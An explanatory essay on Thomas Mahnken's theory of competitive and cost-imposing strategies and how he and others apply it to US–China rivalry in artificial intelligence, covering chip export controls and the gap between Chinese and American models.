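# Thomas Mahnken on competitive strategies and the US–China contest in artificial intelligence

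## What a competitive strategy is

A competitive strategy is a peacetime plan to gain an advantage over a particular rival by using one's own lasting strengths against that rival's lasting weaknesses. American defence analysts developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for the contest with the Soviet Union. Thomas Mahnken, an American strategist, has spent much of his career adapting it to the contest with China, and on 25 June 2025 he applied it to artificial intelligence in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. His short 2017 paper setting out the framework does not mention AI, and its examples come mostly from the Cold War and the military balance around China.

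Mahnken is president and chief executive of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank in Washington, according to its press release of 28 July (CSBA 2026). According to CSBA's biographical page, *Thomas G. Mahnken*, he worked in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and was deputy assistant secretary of defense for policy planning from 2006 to 2009, when he helped to write the 2008 National Defense Strategy. The page also lists his later service on the 2018 and 2022 commissions that reviewed that strategy's successors for Congress. CSBA takes money from private foundations, government agencies and corporations, as Mahnken (2020) acknowledges in *Forging the Tools of 21st Century Great Power Competition*. His government career and CSBA's government funding are relevant to his calls for more strategic planning.

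### From Marshall's office to the 2012 volume

The idea of a competitive strategy builds on Andrew Marshall's work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. In a 1972 paper, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, he advised American planners to treat the nuclear arms race as an open-ended contest between two large sets of organisations, each limited by its budget and habits, and to look for fields in which the United States could compete more efficiently than its rival. The following year he became the first director of the Office of Net Assessment, where he stayed until January 2015.

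Net assessment compares two rivals over the long term, covering their organisations, habits and trends as well as their weapons. The director's official remit, which the Department of Defense (2026) reproduces, was to compare the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military power with those of other countries, to spot threats and opportunities early. Andrew Krepinevich, who ran CSBA before Mahnken, writes in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) that Marshall wanted his staff to distrust conventional wisdom, and that the office sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's leaders so that the bureaucracy could not water them down. Krepinevich credits the office with concluding in the 1990s, when few in Washington worried about China, that Beijing intended to build the means to overturn the American-led order.

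An assessment of this kind only makes a comparison, and a competitive strategy is one way a government may act on the result. In the 1980s the Pentagon tried and failed to make competitive strategy a formal method of defence planning. Michael Haas (2014), reviewing *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century*, reports the explanation given by Gordon Barrass, a contributor to the book, that the American armed forces clung to their own ingrained habits, the sort of weakness the method was supposed to exploit in the Soviet Union.

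Mahnken's *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century* (2012), the book Haas was reviewing, revived the idea with China as the rival. It grew out of a 2010 conference at the US Naval War College. The contributors, several of whom had worked for Marshall, dedicated it to him. According to Haas, Mahnken argued in the introduction that China had been competing militarily with the United States for at least fifteen years while Washington focused elsewhere, and that the Americans should now compete deliberately.

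### The premises

Mahnken (2017) gives the most compact statement of the framework in a four-page research brief, *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*. The framework rests on a few premises, and its value depends on how well they hold.

A competitive strategy needs a named rival rather than "an abstraction", Mahnken writes, because everything later in the plan depends on what that particular opponent wants, fears and tends to do. The opponent will also respond, often in unexpected ways, so he suggests thinking in three moves: an action, the rival's response, and a counter-action that takes advantage of the response. The planner should have at least a rough idea of the response before acting, and can then use the actual response to shape the counter-action.

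A competitive strategy has limited aims. It relies mainly on what armed forces could do, using them to deter or coerce a rival rather than to defeat it. It succeeds if the rival's leaders change their behaviour.

A competitive strategy has a long horizon because rivalries between great powers last for decades. Some end amicably, as Britain's with the United States did, and others end in war, as Britain's with Germany did. Over decades, a strategist can benefit from delaying a rival's most dangerous weapon, even if the rival eventually gets it.

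Both sides have limited money, people and technology, so whatever a rival uses for one purpose it cannot use for another. Governments are also made up of bureaucracies with their own preferences and cultures, so they do not act as a single decision-maker. Mahnken expects them to perform well below their potential.

The method depends most on the last premise, that the two sides differ in lasting ways which a planner can discover and use. Stephen Peter Rosen, who wrote the main theoretical chapter of the 2012 volume, treated this as a precondition. In Haas's account of that chapter, the method suits an opponent made up of old, structured organisations with predispositions that an outsider can trigger. It is much less useful against an opponent that reorganises often or whose habits are hard to read. John Battilega, another contributor, added that the target's system for acquiring weapons must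 not be more agile than the American one. Haas thought this should worry an American defence industry "plagued by massive schedule delays and cost overruns". It should also worry anyone who wants to apply the method to AI, where a plan based on current weaknesses may be out of date within a year. That last point is an inference from Battilega's condition, and the 2017 brief does not discuss it.

These premises separate a competitive strategy from a strategy for war. Mahnken notes that in peacetime uncertainty is greater, leaders accept less risk, and the effects of a decision take longer to show. A planner may retire before it is clear whether a decision worked.

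They also separate it from an arms race, in which each side tries to match or outbuild the other. A competitive strategist may welcome a rival's buildup. In the 2012 volume, James Thomas and Evan Montgomery argued that America benefits from China's reliance on anti-access weapons, meaning missiles and other systems that keep American forces away from China's coast. They argued that this reliance holds back Chinese investment in forces that could fight far from home, and that America should therefore encourage it. The argument is ingenious, but those same missiles threaten American ships and bases.

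A government can use "competition" as a slogan to describe a rivalry without having a competitive strategy, which requires choosing where to compete and what to give up. Mahnken recounts that the word entered official policy with the National Security Strategy of 2017 and the National Defense Strategy of 2018, which both took rivalry with China and Russia as their starting point. His history of the 1990s shows how easily institutions can adopt new language without making such choices. The armed services took up the language of a "revolution in military affairs", but kept most of the big weapons programmes they had begun late in the Cold War and relabelled them.

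### Four families of strategy

Mahnken sorts competitive strategies into four families, which a government can combine. In his review of the 2012 volume *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century*, Brent Novak finds the same four concepts in Bradford Lee's chapter.

Denial means convincing a rival's leaders that they cannot achieve their political aims by military means. Mahnken's example is Taiwan, which could harden itself against Chinese coercion by using the right weapons and the natural barrier of the Taiwan Strait. He thinks the spread of precision weapons increasingly favours denial, even for small states.

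Cost imposition leaves a rival able to achieve its aim but makes doing so so costly that its leaders come to prefer an accommodation. It can also steer a rival into wasteful or less threatening spending. American bombers, for example, led the Soviet Union to spend money on air defence. The distinction between cost imposition and denial is less clear than the definitions suggest. Mahnken first defines denial as persuading a rival that success is impossible, but in the next sentence he asks the defender to show only that the attacker cannot succeed "at an acceptable cost", which is nearly the definition of cost imposition.

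Attacking a competitor's strategy means inducing the rival to act in ways that defeat its own purposes, or shaking its confidence in its preferred way of fighting. AirLand Battle, a doctrine the US Army and Air Force developed in the 1970s and 1980s, was meant to make Soviet leaders doubt that their war plan would work. It combined American technology with close knowledge of how the Soviets fought, including their need to choreograph operations in advance. Mahnken sees China doing the same to the United States, using anti-access weapons to make Washington doubt the way it has projected power overseas since 1945.

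Attacking a competitor's political system means exploiting and influencing factions within the rival's government, which is narrower than regime change. The example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. According to the account Mahnken cites, from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, the announcement set off a debate in Moscow. Advocates of a high-technology race in space weapons won the debate at first, then lost their standing when they could not deliver the weapons. This family of strategies is the hardest to reconcile with the premise of limited aims, because a government that learns of foreign efforts to exploit its internal divisions has little reason to believe that the aims are limited, whatever the foreign planners intend.

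Mahnken judges a strategy to be working if it costs the rival more than it costs the country using it, widens that country's options while narrowing the rival's, and leaves the rival reacting. He rated recent American performance as poor by these measures. He compared the US position in 2017 to that of the 1950s, when Washington was still working out its long-term strategy, rather than that of the 1980s.

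### What reviewers praised and doubted

Reviewers mostly welcomed *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century* (2012). Haas thought few analysts had previously offered a coherent framework for dealing with China, and he valued the book's emphasis on knowing both the opponent and oneself in depth. He called it "solid – if somewhat hidebound". Raghavendra Mishra (2013), writing in an Indian maritime journal, found it useful though Western in outlook, and cautioned that India's relationship with China differs too much from America's for India to adopt the book's approach unchanged.

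Haas's most damaging doubt is about the historical evidence. Several contributors credit competitive strategies with distorting Soviet military spending and straining the Soviet economy. But the Pentagon formally adopted the method only shortly before the Cold War ended, and soon dropped it, so Haas calls the links between the theory, American decisions and the outcome "somewhat tenuous". Defenders of the framework have no good reply to this. Mahnken grants in 2017 that Cold War analogies can mislead, then takes his main examples for two of his four families from the Cold War. He ends by asserting that a thoughtful long-term strategy "can only improve" American performance. Nothing in the brief supports so strong a claim, and a thoughtful strategy can still rest on a misreading of the rival.

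Novak asked whether competitive strategies might set off the military build-ups and tensions they are supposed to manage, and complained that Mahnken never really addresses the question. Mishra notes that Rosen, in the same volume, lists provocation and escalation among the standard objections. Mahnken's later answer is that China and Russia were already competing, so the United States could choose only between competing consciously and competing badly. That answers the complaint that talk of rivalry creates rivalry, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular move will frighten Beijing into something worse. The brief does tell planners to watch for unwanted second-order effects, but its tests of success measure only advantage, so a strategy could pass all of them while making war more likely.

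The framework is less vulnerable to the criticism that it is too military. Novak pointed out that the chapters on China hardly discussed trade, although the American and Chinese economies depend on each other in a way the American and Soviet economies never did. The 2017 brief asks planners to consider economic and political costs as well as military ones, although its examples are still military. The 2020 report goes further, with sections on alliances, technology, the economy and political warfare in its chapter on the Cold War.

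Haas also thought that the contributors overestimated how willing Asian countries would be to line up against China, and that those who claimed the approach would not impede cooperation with Beijing were either intellectually dishonest or naive. He reported Mahnken's own admission that American scholars and officials were far from knowing China's strategic habits as well as their predecessors had known the Soviet Union's. This is a serious gap on the framework's own terms, because a planner who cannot predict a rival's response cannot plan the second of the three moves, let alone the third.

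### The Office of Net Assessment since 2025

The Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office whose job was to supply that knowledge, lost its staff in March 2025. On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that reassigned all the employees and cancelled the office's research contracts. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. Breaking Defense obtained the memo and reported on it in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025).

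The office had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion, according to *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Its critics had a case. Senator Charles Grassley called it wasteful and ineffective, and had asked Hegseth in February what net assessments it had produced since 2007. Others said it had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan for distant ones the country might never fight. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged the motive for closing it at least partly political, citing a Defense Department post on X that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax".

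Mahnken objected, telling the New York Times that the country was in "a period that looks a lot like the Cold War" and was doing away with an office that had helped its leaders through the Cold War itself. He was defending a former employer, and he used the analogy less carefully than he had in 2017, but his objection follows from his premises.

The closure seems to have been temporary. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* says the Pentagon later restored the office on a reduced budget, and the Washington Post reported the restoration on 24 October 2025. But the Department of Defense's list of key officials, dated 5 August 2026, still shows both the office and the post of director as disestablished. It lists no director after James Baker, who succeeded Marshall in 2015 and left on the day of Hegseth's memo.

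## Cost imposition and deterrence

Mahnken set out his theory of cost imposition in *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (2014), a primer for a project on maritime Asia at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Kasai (葛西, 2020) summarised it for the journal of Japan's naval staff college in *「コスト強要戦略」の現代的意義* ("The present-day significance of cost-imposing strategies"). Like competitive strategies in general, cost imposition as the primer defines it is for peacetime and has limited aims. Kasai stresses that the costs must change the rival's decisions rather than only make it poorer, and that the rival's spending must go into fields that do not threaten the side imposing the costs.

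This is narrower than common usage. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020), who write on cyber strategy, describe cost imposition as threatening or inflicting costs to influence an opponent in a crisis or armed conflict. They argue that the idea needs rethinking for the contest in cyberspace.

Even Mahnken's version of cost imposition covers both deterring a threatening act and steering a rival's budget into something harmless. An official who has not said which he wants can claim that deterrence worked if the rival holds back, or that steering worked if the rival spends.

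The primer divides costs into these kinds:

- Economic costs fall on money, skilled people and technology. American stealth aircraft made existing Soviet air defences outdated, and late in the Cold War American controls on technology transfer pushed Moscow into developing its own at greater expense.
- Military costs make a rival's forces less efficient or less effective. The threat of cyber attack, for instance, obliges a rival to encrypt the data it sends.
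- Political and diplomatic costs damage a rival's standing. Governments protested when China's 2007 anti-satellite test filled orbits with debris, and again in 2013 when it declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea. Such costs do not last long, but more states can impose them.

American limits on selling AI chips to China may be a current example of a technology cost. Persuasion's *A Strategy to Contest Beijing* recommends denying China strategic technologies partly to impose this kind of cost.

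The primer lists six conditions for success, including a specific rival, good timing and enough information to judge the effects. These conditions are nearly the same as the premises of the 2017 brief. According to Kasai, the primer also concedes that economic costs work best on a weak economy, such as the Soviet Union's in the past or North Korea's now, and are hard to impose on one that has grown as China's has.

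### Bombers and air defences

The standard example of cost imposition is the contest between American bombers and Soviet air defences from the 1950s to the 1980s. The United States moved first by building and keeping a large bomber force. It wanted the bombers anyway to carry nuclear weapons, so any cost they imposed on Moscow was an added benefit.

Such a move works only if the rival knows about it and takes it seriously, because a secret weapon imposes no cost in peacetime. Soviet leaders also had to choose how to respond to the bombers. They could have relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation and left their airspace thinly guarded, but they built an expensive network of air defences. Mahnken lists concern for the security of the homeland among the Soviet habits that American planners understood and exploited.

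According to Kasai's account of the primer, Soviet spending on air defence left fewer resources for other services and for attack, which made Soviet forces as a whole less effective. The United States countered with stealth aircraft, which radar could hardly detect. These made the existing defences outdated, so Moscow had to spend more or accept the gap. Mahnken uses the bombers and stealth as separate examples, but together they illustrate all three moves of his sequence.

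The example would be more convincing if Kasai, who calls the air defences costly, gave figures for them and for the bombers. Even with a reliable total, only part of the Soviet spending might count as a cost the bombers imposed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to guard their territory, which Germany had invaded in 1941. Likewise, the American cost includes only bombers that the United States would not otherwise have bought. Historians can only estimate what each side would have spent without the contest.

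### Why the price of a weapon misleads

Analysts can misjudge even the visible costs of a weapon if they count only its purchase price. A ballistic missile costs less than the defences needed to shoot it down, but that doesn't prove the side with the missiles has the advantage. Jacob Heim, a defence researcher at RAND, points out in *It's Our Move* that somebody has to operate, support and launch the missile. His example is the US Army's 56th Artillery Brigade, which had 6,315 military personnel and 108 Pershing II medium-range missiles in Germany in the 1980s. At a notional $50,000 a person, the personnel alone would cost more than $315 million a year. Buying one comparable missile in 2019 might have cost about $16 million, a figure Heim takes from a CSBA report.

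Heim is right that the price of a weapon is a poor guide to the cost of the force, but the comparison overstates the gap because it sets a whole brigade's personnel costs against the price of a single missile. Divided among 108 missiles, those costs come to about $2.9 million a year each, less than a fifth of the purchase price. The cumulative cost per missile passes the purchase price in the sixth year. Over twenty years it would reach about $58 million, between three and four times the purchase price, excluding launchers, fuel and bases.

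He wants analysts to count these costs on both sides and over several rounds. An analysis that stops after one side's move overstates that side's advantage, because the rival will adapt. He would also hold the military balance constant and ask what each side must spend to maintain it. For the contest between Chinese missiles and American air bases, the measure might be how many sorties the Americans could still fly under the most effective attack. Without such a fixed point, an analyst cannot tell whether a country is spending more to get ahead or to keep its current position. Heim thinks the United States should leave contests in which it has a fundamental disadvantage.

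Batt, Blatchford and colleagues (2024) have since proposed a systematic way to identify cost-imposing moves and possible responses, and to measure them in budgets and resources over a long period. Someone using such a model must still judge which response the rival will choose.

### Objections and replies

Kenneth Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, opens a study that Brookings published in 2014 with a story from a Pentagon budget review. He was comparing two fighter programmes, one of which was obviously more capable and cost-effective. A colleague replied that the other would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman did not understand the argument, had no answer to it, and gave way. The story shows how easily people can use the phrase to defend a weak programme when nobody has to say what the rival will do or what costs it will bear.

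Ekman still came to favour the approach. In *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China*, he looks for a "hardship differential", a response that leaves the rival worse off relative to the country that moved first. He thinks such strategies can succeed against China if planners predict its responses correctly. Because that is difficult, he recommended that the Pentagon revive the competitive-strategies organisation and methods it had adopted in the 1980s and soon dropped, according to Brookings' summary of the study.

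Mahnken's three-move sequence addresses the problem of prediction because the planner can learn from even an unexpected response and use that information in the counter-move. This is reasonable where a wrong guess does little harm, but less reassuring over Taiwan, where a wrong guess could do much more.

Some rivals will bear any cost to get what they want. Kasai observes that if China is this determined to gain sole control of the South China Sea, imposing costs will not stop it. Mahnken's framework has a partial reply, since he wants to combine cost imposition with denial, which does not depend on the costs a rival will bear, but against such a rival only the denial would be effective.

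Cost imposition can also work against the United States. Kasai cites Aaron Friedberg, an American scholar of China policy, who argues that China has applied the theory to better effect than the Americans who prized it, because its precision missiles are cheap compared with what they force the United States and its allies to spend. A 2026 thesis by Andrea Bellavia, a commander, summarised in Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems*, finds that China's regard for the American aircraft carrier has driven massive Chinese investment in countering it. That money bought missiles that threaten carriers, so a rival's spending is not enough to show that a strategy has succeeded. Mahnken himself wrote in 2017 that the United States had ended up on the receiving end of its competitors' cost-imposing strategies, and he took this as a reason for it to choose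 its contests better.

The risk of provocation is harder to answer. Kasai mentions research that treats the 1941 American oil embargo on Japan as cost imposition that ended in the attack on Pearl Harbor. A CNAS (2014) commentary raised a similar worry about the East China Sea. If Japan made a future challenge more costly for China, Beijing might decide that its opportunity was shrinking and act before it was gone. In *Small States Have Options Too* (2016), Mahnken notes that leaders in peacetime often avoid actions that might look provocative, but he does not say when they are right to do so. A gradual rise in costs may be safer than a sudden one, but a rival that expects the rise to continue has the same reason to act early.

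Finally, the Soviet Union had many problems that American planners did not create. Kasai, drawing on Bradford Lee, lists a leadership that could not manage its own succession, public discontent over basic goods, disillusionment with the ideology, and falling oil prices. Mahnken could reply that cost imposition aimed only to change Soviet choices, not to cause collapse, so the bomber case can stand even if the Soviet Union fell for other reasons. That reply is sound, but he departs from it in the 2016 article, where he says that the American strategy "succeeded beyond the wildest imaginations" of its supporters. This credits the strategy with far more than a shift in the Soviet defence budget.

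### Deterrence by detection

In 2020 Mahnken took up the narrower problem of how to stop China or Russia from seizing a neighbour's territory before anyone can react, a move strategists call a fait accompli. *Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim 2020) starts from the premise that a rival is less likely to grab an opportunity if it knows that somebody is watching constantly and can publicise what it does.

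Surveillance could deter a government from attacking in two ways. Earlier warning allows deterrence by denial, because the United States and its allies have time to gather forces and the attack is less likely to succeed. Exposure also imposes costs on the attacker by damaging its reputation and justifying countermeasures. The surveillance only has to be good enough to make the attacker doubt that the plan will work.

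The authors assign surveillance to large uncrewed aircraft, some of which can stay up for more than 30 hours, alongside satellites and crewed aircraft. They want models without stealth because a visible aircraft reminds the rival that it is being watched, and an attack on the aircraft would be evidence of hostile intent. Drawing on industry figures, they estimate that keeping one Reaper drone on patrol around the clock for a year would cost $59 million, compared with $1.8 billion for a crewed aircraft.

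The plan needs 92 aircraft, half in the Western Pacific and half in Europe, which would cost about $1.4 billion a year to operate. The authors say this requires no extra spending because the Pentagon would have flown the aircraft anyway. That is true only if the Pentagon keeps the aircraft, and the authors acknowledge that the Air Force planned to retire its non-stealthy drones.

In December 2021, Emily Harding of CSIS called the concept a bad idea, arguing that both the technical capability and a credible will to respond were lacking. Less than three months later, Russia invaded Ukraine despite weeks of public warnings from Washington that it would. Mahnken and his co-authors could answer that they meant the concept for opportunistic grabs, and that Russia had long been preparing this war. But their best-known historical example, the American photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962,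 gives them little support. The photographs exposed a deployment that was already under way, and reversing it took a naval blockade and the threat of war.

Automated analysis has a small supporting role in the concept. The authors mention in passing that the network would need "feature recognition algorithms" and that "data analytics", along with sensors and communications, make round-the-clock awareness possible. The aircraft have some simple autonomy. A Reaper that loses its command link, for example, can continue along a pre-assigned route and return to base. Better AI could ease Harding's first objection by sorting through footage faster than human analysts can. It would not address her second, because deterrence depends on Beijing or Moscow believing that somebody will act on the evidence.

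### Selective disclosure

A new weapon can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a rival that knows can start to counter it. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, proposes managing this trade-off deliberately. An ordinary weapons programme is public from the start. A classified programme hides the weapon, or its main features, to delay countermeasures. Selective disclosure reveals a capability to provoke a response, preferably an expensive one.

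Whether a state should reveal a capability depends on how much the capability matters to the rival, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how quickly and easily the rival could counter it, and how soon the state could make its next move. A capability that the rival can counter only slowly and expensively is a good candidate, particularly if a successor is nearly ready. *Selective Disclosure* also recommends less straightforward disclosures, such as hinting at a weapon that does not exist or showing off an abandoned project so that the rival spends money countering it. An article version in War on the Rocks cites the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as successes against the Soviet Union.

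*Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in the journal *International Security*, identifies some of the same pressures in how states behave. States are more likely to signal a secret capability if it can be duplicated, and their decision also depends on how well the rival could counter it.

If a rival catches a government bluffing about weapons it doesn't have, that government will find it harder to deter with real ones. Mahnken recognises that disclosures need credible channels, and that the United States could itself fall for Chinese or Russian exaggeration. He adds that judging a rival's likely reaction would take a dedicated intelligence effort, because Americans still know China and Russia less well than they once knew the Soviet Union.

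Mahnken suggests that the United States might benefit if rivals worried about the security of their nuclear deterrent, because they would then move money from conventional forces into protecting it. They might also build more warheads, or plan to launch them sooner in a crisis. He does call for a way to assess the risks of each disclosure, but his suggestion deserves more caution than he gives it, because a rival's fear of losing its nuclear forces is among the most dangerous things a state could deliberately encourage.

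The argument of *Selective Disclosure* touches on artificial intelligence only through the word "autonomy". Mahnken suggests that revealing unexpected progress in "autonomy, hypersonics, or directed energy" might make a rival feel short of time and provoke it into a costly response. He treats autonomy as something to reveal, not as a tool for deciding what to reveal. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* later explicitly listed AI-powered systems among the capabilities that states may choose to show or hide. The bomber example fits neither autonomy nor AI well, because air defences could not attack anyone. A rival that responds to an American disclosure by speeding up its own work on autonomous weapons, however, may end up with better weapons.

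## AI as a long contest between two systems of innovation

*The Decisive Decade* (Cheung and Mahnken 2023), published two years before Mahnken testified on AI, is his most detailed comparison of American and Chinese innovation. It compares the two countries' techno-security systems, its term for the organisations that produce a country's strategic, dual-use and defence technology. Tai Ming Cheung, the first author, is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who studies Chinese innovation. The report is mostly about the defence industry and mentions AI only in passing, for example in a list of new fields in which China might claim leadership. But Mahnken's written testimony cites it for the contrast on which his argument about AI depends.

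### Two systems, five verdicts

The American system is market-driven and works from the bottom up. It took shape during the Second World War and the early Cold War, when the government paid for basic science, set up national laboratories and worked closely with private companies. The government's share has since shrunk. The Department of Defense accounted for 36 per cent of the world's research and development spending in 1960 and 3.6 per cent at the start of the 2020s. By the late 2010s the five largest American technology companies spent ten times as much on research as the five largest defence contractors, and the Pentagon was often late to adopt what the technology companies produced.

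The Chinese system is state-led and top-down, based on a planning model that Beijing copied from the Soviet Union in the 1950s. It can concentrate people and money on a few priorities, as it did for nuclear weapons and the space programme. Its leaders call for self-reliance while importing a great deal of foreign technology. Cheung and Mahnken explain this contradiction by saying that imports meet immediate needs while self-reliance is the long-term goal.

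They then name five factors that will decide the contest. The last column of the table is an inference from their reasoning.

| Factor | Verdict in 2023 | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat perception | China ahead, having mobilised about two decades earlier | A sustained American effort that crises elsewhere do not interrupt |
| Leadership and coordination | Even | Technological change that clearly rewards either central direction or scattered effort |
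| Governance of firms and laboratories | United States far ahead | Chinese firms that thrive despite state controls and crackdowns |
| Public-private ties and civil-military integration | United States ahead | American technology firms that lose interest in government work |
| Self-reliance and global engagement | United States ahead | Wide foreign dependence on Chinese technology |

Each verdict is one paragraph of judgement, without scores or weights, so readers cannot check whether three American leads outweigh one Chinese lead, although the authors say the American leads are in especially important areas. The verdict on public-private ties also fits badly with their evidence. Earlier, they describe that relationship as strained, the Pentagon's purchasing system as too complex to reform, and the whole arrangement as a strength that may become a weakness. In the final chapter, they still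 give the United States a "significant advantage" and call its model "well-developed, if aging".

The tie on leadership depends on whether technology will change gradually or radically, which Cheung and Mahnken leave open. They think the American model suits routine development and China's suits rapid catch-up and risky, disruptive technology. AI doesn't fit that division well, because it is as disruptive as any technology of the period, yet private American companies built the leading systems without central direction. China's AI developers don't fully fit the statist description either. University researchers founded Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, in 2019, and the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In 2023 Cheung and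 Mahnken expected private firms to stay in a secondary role for the long term. Z.ai is some evidence against that, though Chinese developers also receive state money.

### The argument Mahnken made to Congress

Mahnken testified on 25 June 2025 before the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), lists two other witnesses. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, described one race for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expected that "powerful AI" could be built by late 2026 or early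 2027.

Mahnken offered no such date. He called the rivalry "a long-term techno-security competition" that would shape the global political order. (The written version, Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, misprints "competition" as "cooperation".) He said it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop or how people would adopt it, so he based his argument on the differences between the two societies, which he takes to be more durable.

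He said American innovation is at its best when the government leaves free enterprise to be creative, while creating demand and regulating where necessary. China, in his view, is a fast follower that quickly absorbs and improves what others invent: "It feeds on outside innovation such as ours." He expected the Communist Party to use AI to tighten control over a low-trust society, and American companies, working in a high-trust society, to use it to help individuals realise their potential.

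The fast-follower claim is simpler than the account in *The Decisive Decade*, which notes that Beijing was changing its model to put original innovation ahead of absorbing foreign technology. Mahnken gave the committee no evidence for his contrast between high-trust and low-trust societies. The claim about different ends is plausible for government uses of AI but much weaker for commercial products. By 2026 American companies were using both Chinese and American models for customer service and programming.

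Mahnken concluded from these differences that the United States should build on the strengths of its democratic system, because "We will never out-authoritarian the authoritarians." It could fail by being too cautious, or by carelessly letting China "poach our innovations and steal our data". He told the House Select Committee on the CCP that better protection was necessary, "but we shouldn't imagine that we can win merely by playing defense". For offence, he proposed strong government demand for AI in areas vital to national security and the economy. He also wanted countermeasures to China's efforts to acquire and use American data and infrastructure.

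The opening statement follows Mahnken's 2017 framework in naming a rival, taking a long view and building on lasting differences. It leaves out the hardest part of the framework, which is predicting how the rival will respond and preparing the next move. An opening statement has little room for that, but without it the committee had a list of aims and no way to choose between them.

### Export controls and the nuclear comparison

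Moolenaar asked Mahnken what the Cold War controls on nuclear technology could teach Congress about AI. Mahnken, whose first job in defence was on export controls, called them "extremely important" but said they would not be enough, because over time the Chinese and others "are going to get better". He said controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even though North Korea and Iran had since reached or passed the threshold. The controls worked because governments could restrict "a very well-defined set of technologies" and know-how that only a few people held.

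He let the committee draw the contrast with AI, which holds better for some parts of AI than for others. Ideas, published research and downloadable models spread easily, but advanced chips are closer to the nuclear case. At the same hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres pointed out that a single company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Clark thought China was several years from matching ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. But Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in the previous year.

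Asked later what the United States must do, Mahnken said the government had "an important role to try to slow down the Chinese". He referred to measures already passed or under consideration without naming any. He also warned against simply letting the free market rule, citing a saying he attributed to Lenin that capitalists would sell communists the noose to hang the capitalists with.

### Do chip controls deny, impose costs or delay?

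Mahnken did not mention cost imposition in his statement or in any of his answers at the hearing. Clark spoke of the need to "deny the direct flow of compute", the processing power that AI needs, to China. But he meant withholding a resource, whereas denial in Mahnken's sense would have to convince Beijing that it could not achieve its aim. Chip controls have not done that, since Chinese companies kept releasing competitive models with Beijing's continued support.

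Cost imposition fits better, though only in part. Like the Cold War limits on technology transfer, chip controls could raise China's costs by forcing it to pay smugglers, make do with worse chips or build its own industry. But a Chinese chip industry could supply both AI companies and the armed forces, whereas Soviet spending on air defence went into something harmless.

Mahnken himself said that the controls slow China down, and that may be the most accurate description of them. His framework values delay, but the value of a delay depends on what the United States does with the time and how quickly it closes the gaps that China finds. Beall described several of these gaps. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips through cloud services, or download openly published American models and run them on the chips they had. He supported one bill to require tracking of exported chips and another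 to restrict the cloud access. China had already made the second move in the three-move sequence, while Congress was still debating the third.

Controls could also speed up Chinese self-reliance, and *The Decisive Decade* gives historical grounds for that worry. Cheung and Mahnken count the current separation as the third time China has lost access to foreign technology. The Soviet Union withdrew its help in the 1960s, which severely damaged China's young defence industry but forced the country to work harder on its own technology. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, the United States and the European Community halted military cooperation. A decade later, when Beijing wanted a rapid military build-up and was still largely cut off from Western suppliers, it turned to its neglected domestic arms makers. The industry's revenues roughly tripled between 2009 and 2021, from 958 billion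 to 2,946 billion yuan.

That history is weaker evidence than it looks. China also bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of Russian weapons, parts and know-how from the 1990s onward, so its arms makers did not recover alone. It has no comparable second supplier for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Beijing also wanted self-reliance long before Washington restricted AI chips, so only part of its spending on chips is a response to the controls. Cheung and Mahnken expected a full separation to hurt China's techno-security system far more than America's, and they may well be right about the next several years. But the Soviet case suggests that China can suffer the damage and pursue self-reliance at the same time, and that the pursuit may outlast the damage.

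### How far behind China is

China's best AI models have trailed the American ones by a fairly short and steady interval, as they should if China is a fast follower. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.

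Measurements from 2026 are similar. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. V4 looked roughly equal to the best American models on the tests DeepSeek had selected for its own report, but it fell behind on the set CAISI had fixed in advance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, ranked third on an independent index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and named export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

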